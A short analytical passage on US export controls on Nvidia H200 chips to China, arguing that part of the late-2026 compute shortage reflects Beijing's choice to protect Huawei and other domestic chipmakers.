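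The opponents were right that Beijing would protect Huawei's market. Their main claim, that the H200 would relieve the shortage, went largely untested because so few chips arrived. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, but Beijing was evidently willing to tolerate the shortage to help its own chipmakers. If the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong were running in mainland data centres, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. Some of the shortage in late 2026 is therefore Beijing's choice, which makes the effect of American controls harder to measure from now on. Attributing the whole shortage to those controls would overstate their effect.
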